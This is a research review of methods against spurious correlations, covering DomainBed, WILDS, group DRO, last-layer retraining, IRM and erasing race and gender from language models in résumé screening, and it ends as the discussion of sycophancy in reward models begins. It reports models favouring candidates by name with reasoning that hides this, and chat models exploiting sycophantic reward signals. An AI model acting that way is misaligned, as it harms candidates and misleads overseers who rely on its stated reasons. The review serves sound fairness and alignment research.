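Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each divided into environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. In Terra Incognita, they are cameras that photograph wild animals in different places. Each network trains on all the environments but one, then classifies images from the one left out. For every method and every left-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

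The methods included IRM, domain-adversarial training, and CORAL. Domain-adversarial training trains an adversary to tell the environments apart. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of their representations. It is therefore close to erasing the environment with LEACE or its quadratic extensions, except that the network can adapt during training.

The table shows average accuracy on the hidden environments under three rules for choosing each method's settings.

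| Data used to choose the settings | Plain training | IRM | Domain-adversarial | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.1% |

Under each rule, none of the eight methods beat plain training by more than one point.

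Earlier papers had found larger gains partly because they compared their methods with weak baselines. On Office-Home, a dataset of images of everyday objects, the best published method had reached 65.5% accuracy, and plain training now reached 67.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the improvement to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (randomly altering the training images). They accept that further improvements of this kind might also help some of the other methods.

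Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that augmentation is a way of removing features. They randomly cropped and flipped the images, shifted their colors and turned some of them gray, while keeping the labels the same. A network trained on such images is less likely to rely on color. So "plain training" in DomainBed already discouraged some spurious features, but by changing the inputs rather than the representations.

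Researchers still use DomainBed, and the best scores have risen only a little. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) lists results for five DomainBed datasets. SWAD, which looks for parameter values at which small changes barely affect the error, has the highest average, 66.9%. MIRO, which keeps a network's representations close to those it had before fine-tuning, averages 65.9%. Neither method tries to identify and remove a spurious feature. CORAL averages 64.1% and IRM 62.5%.

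Sazdar and colleagues took these scores from earlier work but ran plain training themselves, and it averaged 65.7%. In the original DomainBed results, it averages 63.8% on the same five datasets. Rerunning the baseline therefore changed its score by almost two points, more than most of the differences between methods. Sazdar and colleagues' own method deletes network weights that different environments push in opposite directions during training. It averaged 65.9%, 0.2 points above their plain training.

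### WILDS

DomainBed's shifts are partly artificial, since few applications need a classifier trained on photographs to recognize cartoons. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. The datasets include tissue slides from five hospitals, photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and 448,000 online comments, some of which mention demographic groups. Koh and colleagues chose only datasets on which the shift clearly hurts plain training.

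Where they could, they also checked that the test data weren't simply harder. On satellite images, plain training reached 32.3% accuracy in the worst region. Adding images from the test period to the training data raised this to 48.6%, so the same kind of network could do much better on the same test.

They then tried CORAL, IRM and group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group of examples has the highest error. The table shows five of the ten datasets. The wildlife scores are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and count every species equally. The other scores are accuracies.

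| Task | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumors, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Land use, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Review ratings, reviewers with low accuracy | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

IRM did worse than plain training on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues tried it, sometimes by a wide margin. Scores on the tumor dataset vary by six to eight points between runs, so the differences there are weak evidence.

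The clear exception is toxic comment detection, where all three methods gained about 10 points or more. Unlike in the other tasks, the test data contains the same demographic groups as the training data, and the researchers know which groups matter. The model only has to stop treating the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, without also having to adapt to an unfamiliar hospital or camera.

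*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists a best worst-group accuracy of 72.9% on toxic comments, compared with 63.2% for its plain training. The 72.9% is about three points above what group DRO achieved in 2020, although the two studies use different language models.

### Benchmarks with one known spurious feature

Waterbirds and CelebA resemble the toxicity task, since their designers know the spurious feature and can label it. The four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images. Misclassifying every image in the smallest group would raise a network's average training error by only 1.2 percentage points, so plain training penalizes those mistakes only slightly.

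The simplest fix is group reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight. An image from the smallest group then counts 62 times as much as one from the largest. Group DRO, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced, goes further and minimizes the error of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\;\big|\;\text{group } g\big]$$

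Throughout training, the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high errors. It needs a group label for every training example but doesn't need to find the background in the network's representations.

Klochkov and colleagues compared group DRO with their own concept-removal method, which penalizes the weights of a linear probe during training. Their method needs a separate set of examples with and without the concept, but no group labels for the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

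| Benchmark | Plain training | Concept removal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.2% | 57.4% | 72.7% |
| Digits with striped backgrounds | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |

Concept removal beat plain training on three of the four benchmarks but did 17 points worse on Waterbirds. On Colored MNIST, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as color and background are harder to remove than high-level ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Joint Subspace Estimation did much better than plain training on Waterbirds by erasing the background.

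Erasure can beat plain training when the spurious feature is known, but it is less reliable than group DRO. It also has no clear advantage over reweighting, since balanced sampling did about as well as Joint Subspace Estimation on Waterbirds and better on CelebA.

### The fault is often in the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson examined what a network has learned when it fails on the rare groups of Waterbirds. They trained networks on four versions of the dataset and tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain gray. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

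| Training images | Ordinary test images | Gray backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All backgrounds gray | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without a misleading background, even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird classified about 94% of the worst group correctly. It had learned to recognize the birds almost as well as a network trained on gray backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for each class is roughly a sum of two parts:

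$$\text{score}(\text{image})\approx \text{score}(\text{bird})+\text{score}(\text{background})$$

The network fails when the background term outweighs the bird term. This suggests that the last layer, which combines the features into a score, gives the background too much weight.

They fix this by retraining only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the groups are equally common. This is just a logistic regression, and they report that it matches or beats much more complicated methods on the standard benchmarks.

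A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, might have learned to recognize birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easily recognized handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same kind of object in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. Yet a new last layer could still distinguish coats from dresses well. It did less well with cars and trucks, but it worked well there too if 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

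These results weaken the case for erasure. If the representation already contains the main-task feature and only the weights are wrong, changing the weights is more direct than deleting part of the representation, and it can't damage that feature. It requires some data without the spurious correlation, but most erasers also need labels for the concept.

The last row of the first table matters even more for generalization. A network trained only on gray backgrounds couldn't learn to associate backgrounds with birds during that training. But its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained with a strong spurious correlation. Training with backgrounds that carried no information about the bird gave 91.9%. At least in this experiment, a network learned to ignore the background much better by seeing many irrelevant backgrounds than by seeing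 none.

### How the validation data decide the ranking

IRM trailed plain training under two of DomainBed's three selection rules and led under the third. This difference comes from Colored MNIST. On held-out images from that dataset's two usual training environments, a network that follows color gets about 85% accuracy, while one that uses only the digit can get at most 75%. A researcher who picks the network with the best validation score on these images will therefore pick one that relies on color, even if IRM also produced a better one.

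When models were selected using held-out images from the training environments, plain training scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST and IRM scored 51.8%. When they were selected using images from the test environment, plain training scored 58.5% and IRM scored 70.2%. DomainBed averages over seven datasets, so this 11.7-point lead adds 1.7 points to IRM's overall average. On the other six datasets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind plain training even when test-environment images were used for selection.

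Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Every such rule relies on an assumption about how the later data will relate to the training data, and this assumption can matter as much as the method. Koh and colleagues used validation data from a third set of environments, such as cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. This is more realistic than using the test environment for validation, but IRM still did badly.

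Benchmarks with known groups have a similar problem. Kirichenko and colleagues note that methods described as needing no group labels still relied on validation sets with many examples from the rare groups. In Waterbirds, bird and background are also strongly correlated in the training images but not in the official validation images. Choosing a method's settings on those validation images therefore uses information about the test set, even if the background labels are ignored.

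Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much this help matters. One of the methods they tested, Just Train Twice, trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the examples it got wrong. On records of heart patients from several countries, its worst-group accuracy was 90.2% when they chose the settings using all the group labels, but 67.2% when they used only the accuracy for each diagnosis label. With the same change, a method that reweights the last layer fell from 87.6% to 52.7%. Plain training did better than both methods, scoring 93.3% in either case.

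Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, does well without any group labels. It finds the directions in a representation along which poorly classified examples vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. On Waterbirds it reached 90.1%, compared with 69.1% for their plain training. This is further evidence that changing the last layer can be enough.

But the size of such gains depends heavily on the baseline. Plain training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 69.1% in this study, 73.8% in Kirichenko and colleagues' study and 85.5% in the table from Klochkov and colleagues. MARLA beats the lowest of these by 21 points and the highest by less than 5.

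### Do the benchmarks punish the spurious feature?

Defenders of invariance learning have argued that many of these benchmarks are misspecified, because relying on the spurious feature does not hurt performance on their test sets (Salaudeen et al., 2025).

Suppose that 80% of photographs show the animal clearly and the rest are too blurry to tell. A model that ignores the background classifies all the clear photographs and half of the blurry ones correctly, so it scores 90%. Another model uses the background only when the photograph is blurry. If the usual background appears in a share p of the test photographs, whether clear or blurry, this model scores

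$$0.8+0.2\,p$$

The model that uses the background scores 99% when p is 0.95, as it might be in training. If p falls to 0.7 in a new country, the model scores 94%, which is still better than ignoring the background. The model that ignores the background does better only if p drops below one half. Plain training will therefore score higher on a benchmark whose correlations weaken but don't reverse, and it is the better choice for that shift.

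DomainBed fits this description quite well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the other six, the environment probably changes only how the images look, so a method that removes unstable relations has little to remove.

Averaging can also hide failures. On Colored MNIST, a network that always followed color would average 60% accuracy over the three environments, but it would be wrong 90% of the time in the environment where the correlation between color and label reverses.

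*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows how much the choice of environments matters by adding a fourth one to Colored MNIST. When color has its usual relation to the label in the new environment, the tested methods still do far worse in the reversed environment than in a typical one. When the new environment also reverses this spurious relation, most of that difference disappears, and the standard deviation of their accuracies across environments is below 10 points.

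The misspecification argument explains why invariance methods might fail to beat plain training even if they work as intended, but it isn't evidence that they work. It also doesn't explain why IRM was sometimes much worse than plain training on WILDS, where the shifts are natural and the drops in accuracy are real. And if most real shifts only weaken correlations, developers are right to choose plain training.

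### Contaminated pretraining data

Another complaint is that the supposedly new environment is often already in a pretrained model's training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) uses classifiers to estimate how many natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings, several training sets contain. LAION-200M, a collection of images from the web, has a much larger share of renditions than ImageNet. Even a training set that an earlier study had corrected for overlap with the test images contained many renditions. The paper concludes that earlier scores for generalizing to new kinds of image are very likely too high, and that CLIP, a widely used model trained on web images and captions, has not yet been fairly tested.

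This is a good reason to distrust claims that large models have solved the problem. It is a weaker defense of invariance learning, because DomainBed's networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which has far fewer renditions, and plain training and its rivals started from the same pretraining. Contamination could shrink the differences between methods by making the test too easy for all of them, but we can't infer from this which method would win on a clean test.

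### Better training and adaptation

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have trained IRM badly. Most copied the original method, which computes every update from all 50,000 images of Colored MNIST at once. With batches of 1,000 images, the average accuracy of seven versions of IRM rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. This 1.4-point gain is too small to change the conclusions from DomainBed or WILDS.

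More importantly, Zhang and colleagues criticize how IRM has been tested. Most studies measured accuracy in a single environment with a reversed correlation. A model could do well there by using color in the opposite way, just as the classifier in the worked example for LEACE did best when the correlation reversed. They therefore test each model in many environments and check whether its accuracy stays about the same.

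A newer approach does report large gains. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine labeled data from several sources with a few unlabeled examples from the target, the place where the model will be used. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the source data in the ordinary way, and keep its representation.
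2. Fit a separate last layer for each source k, which gives an estimate P̂ₖ of how labels depend on inputs there. If there is only one source, draw random subsamples and treat each as a source.
3. Train a final classifier to do well under the worst plausible mixture of these estimates,

$$Q(y\mid x)=\sum_k \beta_k\,\hat P_k(y\mid x),$$

where the weights β may vary within limits and the target inputs may also shift slightly.

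Kim and colleagues report that the method substantially outperforms existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, especially when target data are scarce. But it uses inputs from the target, which DomainBed doesn't allow, so its success is weak evidence about IRM. It also doesn't erase anything, since the representation comes from plain training. The final classifier is limited to mixtures of the source estimates, so it isn't protected against a target where the labels follow a rule outside that range.

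### IRM on text

The best recent evidence for invariance learning comes from language. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a study from November 2026, tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created a spurious cue in three ways:

- they inserted a word that depended on the label;
- they inserted a word that shared a hidden cause with the label;
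- they selected texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label.

The cue was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and in the test they reversed it completely.

IRM beat plain training in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, by 7 to 58 points. On film plots with inserted words that depended on the label, plain training scored 14.7% and IRM scored 72.8%. But IRM scored 2 to 12 points lower than plain training on data like the training data, where the cue was still useful.

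The next experiment used short biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. Each task was to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. The person's gender was the usual one for their profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43% with plain training and 79% with IRM. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

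These gains are too large and consistent to dismiss, but the tests suit IRM very well. They have one deliberate spurious cue and two environments that differ in its strength, which is close to the case where Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory predicts success. Grunenwald and colleagues also made a quarter of the labels in the biography task wrong, and Ahuja and colleagues' analysis suggests that such noise can give IRM an advantage. Building the environments required knowing each person's gender. A developer who knew that could simply reweight the biographies, but Grunenwald and colleagues don't compare IRM with reweighting or group DRO. They mention earlier work on sentence pairs in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres, and more when the researchers built them around a known bias.

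Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it. IRM therefore achieved all these gains without changing the representations, which is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' diagnosis. Whether IRM would do as well when the whole language model is trained too is an open question.

A last experiment tested a cue that has a meaning of its own. The name Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive film reviews, and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The table shows accuracy for plain training and for IRM with a strong penalty.

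| Test reviews | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's name agrees with the rating | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No added name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Actor's name contradicts the rating | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but it lost accuracy on reviews without them. Across all the test reviews, plain training was 73.9% accurate and IRM was 70.4% accurate. With a weaker penalty, IRM reached 74.5%, but much of the sensitivity remained. Which method is better depends on how often misleading names will appear.

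### Which shifts the methods help with

Invariance methods help most when the developer can name the spurious feature, the feature varies in the training data, and the later data contain many cases where it misleads. All three conditions hold in Waterbirds, Colored MNIST, the toxicity task and the November 2026 study. Even then, reweighting or retraining the last layer is usually the better first choice, because it is simpler and has stronger evidence behind it. Erasure makes more sense when the developer has examples of the concept but can't label the training data with it, as in Klochkov and colleagues' experiments.

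Some apparent gains from invariance may have another cause. On chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues found that IRM raised worst-group accuracy from about 42% to 71%. But retraining the classifier with equal weight on each diagnosis gave about 75% without any information about patient groups. On the toxicity task, where both methods used validation data with labels for one group, retraining with equal class weights achieved most of IRM's gain.

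None of these methods consistently beats plain training when a new hospital or camera differs from the old ones in many unidentified ways. More varied data, a better pretrained network and careful tuning are safer choices. If the spurious correlation will only weaken, removing the feature can reduce accuracy, as happened with the blurry photographs.

Naming some groups also doesn't protect the others. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that when group DRO leaves out a group, it can do worse on that group than plain training. Training a chat model against sycophancy about politics could similarly leave sycophancy about medicine unchanged or make it worse. Sycophancy toward stated opinions is more like Waterbirds than like a new hospital, because developers can at least name the cue and reverse it in a test, which they can't do for general misalignment.

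## Does erasing race and gender make a language model's decisions fair in new settings?

Erasing race and gender mostly made a language model's decisions fair in new settings in the strongest test so far, which concerned résumé screening. Race and gender suit such tests because researchers can change only the name on a résumé, so any consistent difference in the model's decisions is due to the name.

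### Anti-bias prompts that stop working

Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés with names and pronouns that suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and asked whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal.

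With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work. The racial gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose to 11 points. With a description of Meta, the gap in three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) was 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points in the main results, and 15 for some combinations of model, company and instruction. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

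The gaps favored Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused them, but the gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted it.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap for Meta, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, yet its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it described a military IT background as transferable for Tamika Williams but counted the same background against Todd Baker. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymized résumés containing subtle social and cultural cues and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect varied by model.

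### Editing the models instead

Karvonen and Marks then tried affine editing, which sets every representation to the same neutral value along a chosen direction. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Run each model on a separate, synthetic set of simple decision problems that signal race and gender through names.
2. From the resulting representations, compute a race direction, a gender direction and a neutral value for each, at every layer.
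3. While the model reads a real résumé, set every token's value along both directions to neutral, again at every layer.

The models already made unbiased decisions on the synthetic problems, so the directions had to come from how the models represent race and gender.

With realistic prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all of them. These cases included prompts that combined a description of General Motors with the top-10% rule, which neither the synthetic problems nor the simple prompts contained.

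The best evidence of generalization comes from résumés that signaled race only through college affiliations. The unedited models favored candidates from historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of this gap too, even though Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using names. Deleting names from the résumés would have left this cue in place.

The table shows the cost. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for realistic prompts.

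| Model | MMLU score | Average interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the main reason Gemma-3 12B's average rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if two equally large groups started 15 points apart, moving both to a rate between them would change the average by at most 7.5 points. So the edit also made the model more lenient toward everyone.

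In early trials, deleting the directions outright worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. Karvonen and Marks suspect the cause is Gemma-3's unusually large activations. Suppose men's résumés average 402 along the gender direction and women's average 398. Affine editing moves a typical résumé by 2, to 400, whereas deletion moves it by about 400, to 0.

The study shows that editing beat prompting. It doesn't show that editing beats further training, because Karvonen and Marks didn't test a fine-tuned model.

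### A race subspace that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got less encouraging results with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented profiles of college applicants and job candidates, gave them names that suggested a White, Black, Latino or Asian person, and had the models accept or reject each one. Here too, prompts didn't help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate made its admissions decisions more biased, and some other instructions made it reject everyone.

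For each profile, they took the standard deviation of the decisions under all four races, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Their bias score is the average of these standard deviations over all profiles, times 100. It is 0 if the name never changes a decision and 50 if every profile gets a yes under two races and a no under the other two.

Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search to find where the models represent race. The method copies part of a second applicant's representation into that of a first applicant with a different name and different grades. If the copied part represents only race, the model should then decide as if only the first applicant's name had changed. The search looks for the subspace (a set of directions) that most often produces this result. For Gemma, they settled on 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions, at the last token of one layer. Copying this part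 produced the expected decision in up to 85% of cases.

They then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over many applicants. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but made the model reject everyone in hiring.

The next table shows what happened when they took a subspace fitted to admissions decisions and used it in new settings, again by averaging.

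| New setting | Bias score | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 → 2.7 | 65.6% → 69.8% |
| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 40.9% → 3.8% |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.3 → 4.8 | 53.6% → 74.1% |

The subspace transferred well from admissions to hiring. But with bulleted lists, the bias score fell only because the model rejected nearly every applicant. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole representation reduced bias about as much as averaging the race subspace, so finding the subspace added little. Transfer was even weaker for Llama.

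### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure bias. Suppose that 5 résumés out of 100 get an interview only under a Black name and another 5 get one only under a White name. The name decides the outcome for 10 résumés, and Nguyen and Tan's score counts all of them. Karvonen and Marks would measure no bias, because the interview rates are equal.

After the edit fitted to hiring, the small Gemma model's gap between the races with the highest and lowest acceptance rates fell by 80%, from 7.5 points to 1.5, but its bias score fell by only 38%. Judged by acceptance rates, it did almost as well as the larger models in the other study. So a gap of less than 1 point in those models doesn't show that names rarely changed their decisions.

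The 500 dimensions probably contain more than race, which would explain the failure with bulleted lists. The choice of measure can't explain it. The search selected these dimensions because they affected decisions in one prompt format, so they may include other information that those decisions depend on. Nguyen and Tan's control experiment supports this explanation. With bulleted lists, deleting the race subspace made Gemma reject everyone, whereas deleting 500 random dimensions raised its acceptance rate from 41% to 64%. Karvonen and Marks changed only two directions per layer and didn't choose those directions for their effect on hiring decisions.

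The studies also differ in where they make the edit. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token before the model answers, at one layer, where the representation probably depends heavily on the wording of the question. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to recover race from the rest of the résumé. They also used models four to thirteen times as large. Since nobody has varied these factors one at a time, we don't know how much each one matters. Trying the two-direction edit on Gemma 2B with bulleted lists would be an easy first test.

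### Choosing features by hand

Both studies began with a known bias. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT, a method for finding and removing spurious features that nobody has identified in advance. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labeled by occupation and gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a version with 399,423 biographies and 28 occupations.

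Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small language model's representations of male professors and female nurses only. Gender and profession were therefore perfectly correlated, a situation in which Joint Subspace Estimation can't tell the two concepts apart. SHIFT gets the missing information from human judgment:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers. There were 67.
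2. Read examples of text that activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Switch off the rejected features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

The table shows results on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, with "professor" counting as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

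| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining result is the most impressive. Gender still predicted every label in the training data, so retraining could have taught the classifier to use any trace of gender that SHIFT had missed, but the classifier hardly used gender at all.

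But the task was too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data gives 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group, without any SAE. Most of SHIFT's effect also came from 10 features that respond directly to individual words. Switching off only those 10 gave 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the other 45. SHIFT may therefore have been a complicated way of deleting gendered words. A commenter on the post accepts this criticism but points out that people have to know about a bias before they can delete the words that carry it, whereas SHIFT can reveal an unknown bias. That is an advantage, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it, since the researchers already knew that gender was the problem.

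Later tests on Bias in Bios are inconclusive. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), SAEs specialized for the subject raised worst-group accuracy after SHIFT from 76.0% to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier reduced the gain from specialized SAEs to half a point, with their accuracy at 89.5%.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs, using Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. A program chooses the features, and the score is

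$$S=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where A is accuracy on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the edited classifier does as well as one trained without the bias. By this formula, the original hand-picked features score 0.86 before retraining. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured averages of 0.17 with 10 features and 0.35 with 500 for a standard SAE. The models and tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

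More seriously, Chanin found that the score sometimes fell as SAEs received more training, which would imply that a less trained SAE is better. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with an SAE's true quality when the program switched off many features. Chanin recommends not using the score to evaluate SAEs. These findings are little evidence about whether erasure makes classifiers fairer, but they mean researchers can't rely on this benchmark to find better SAEs for that purpose.

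### Erasing attributes without labels

Employers and websites often don't know the race or gender of the people in their data, and the law may restrict collecting this information. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to erase such attributes without labels for them. Their model predicts whether users will give a high score to an answer on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The prediction shouldn't depend on the gender, country or site standing of the answer's writer.

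Many authors describe themselves in a short profile. The method, H-SAL, turns each question and answer into a representation x and the author's profile into a representation h, and computes how the two vary together:

$$\Omega=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,h_i^{\top}$$

It then finds the k directions in x that covary most strongly with the profiles and projects them out. A yes/no label in place of h would give only one such direction. A profile contains many facts about a person, so it gives many directions, and the developer can choose how many to remove. One edit can also reduce several biases at once.

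Shao and colleagues report that H-SAL often matches or outperforms erasure with explicit labels, both for models that only encode text and for models that generate it. However, the method works only if profiles and answers reveal the attribute in related ways. If men and women wrote different kinds of answers but described themselves identically, H-SAL could not use the profiles to identify gender information in the answers.

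The opposite problem seems more likely to me in practice, because profiles also describe expertise. A user whose profile mentions a linguistics degree probably writes better answers about grammar, so removing everything that covaries with profiles may remove signs of a good answer. The evaluation is also a mild test of generalization, because the test users are new but come from the same sites as the training users. The gender labels are guesses based on display names.

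### Fair to whom, and for which questions?

A model that rejects everyone, as Gemma did after some edits, gets a perfect bias score. Nguyen and Tan also tracked acceptance rates for this reason, but a stable acceptance rate doesn't show that the model is accepting the right people. Choosing candidates at random would treat all races alike and could keep the acceptance rate the same. Neither hiring study tests whether the edited models still prefer better-qualified candidates, and MMLU scores don't measure this.

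Karvonen and Marks also tested a narrow range of conditions. They used IT jobs at a few companies, without detailed job descriptions, and compared only Black with White and male with female candidates. They didn't measure bias by age, disability or pregnancy, which the edit could have increased or reduced. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested several remedies, including projecting a bias direction out of a model's last five layers, and found that reducing one bias can make others worse.

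Sometimes the right answer does depend on race or gender, as with the dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem, which differs between men and women. Karvonen and Marks wanted to neutralize the influence of race and gender on decisions without removing all knowledge of them. The small losses on MMLU suggest that general knowledge survives, but a model could lose the ability to tailor medical advice to women and still score about the same.

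Some evidence suggests that a model's bias can be separated from its knowledge of demographic groups. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off selected SAE features in Gemma-2 9B. This weakened the model's stereotypes about which professions go with which race and gender, but the model could still recognize demographic groups from names.

The removal can also be temporary. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that permanently removing neurons leaves a model unable to adapt when the conversation changes, and proposes masks that the system applies only when the context requires them. Affine editing at run time is already reversible, so a developer could switch it on for résumé screening and off for medical questions. Switching is harder when one conversation needs both settings, for example if a recruiter asks an assistant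 to rank candidates and then asks about maternity leave for the one they hired.

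## Does removing sycophancy and length cues hold up once a model is trained or deployed?

Removing length cues from reward models, whose scores developers use to train chat models, has often kept working on new data, though it can make other behavior worse. Nobody has yet shown that removing sycophancy works as reliably. Agreement with the user is harder to remove than race or gender in a hiring decision, because the user is often right. The removal must also keep working through further training, since a chat model trained to score highly will exploit any bias left in the scores.

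### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A reward model learns from pairs of replies that people have compared. It is usually a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number, the reward r. Training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where x is the conversation, y⁺ the reply that the rater preferred, y⁻ the other reply, and σ the logistic function, which turns the difference in rewards into a probability. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, rewarding agreement lowers the loss whether or not those replies are correct.

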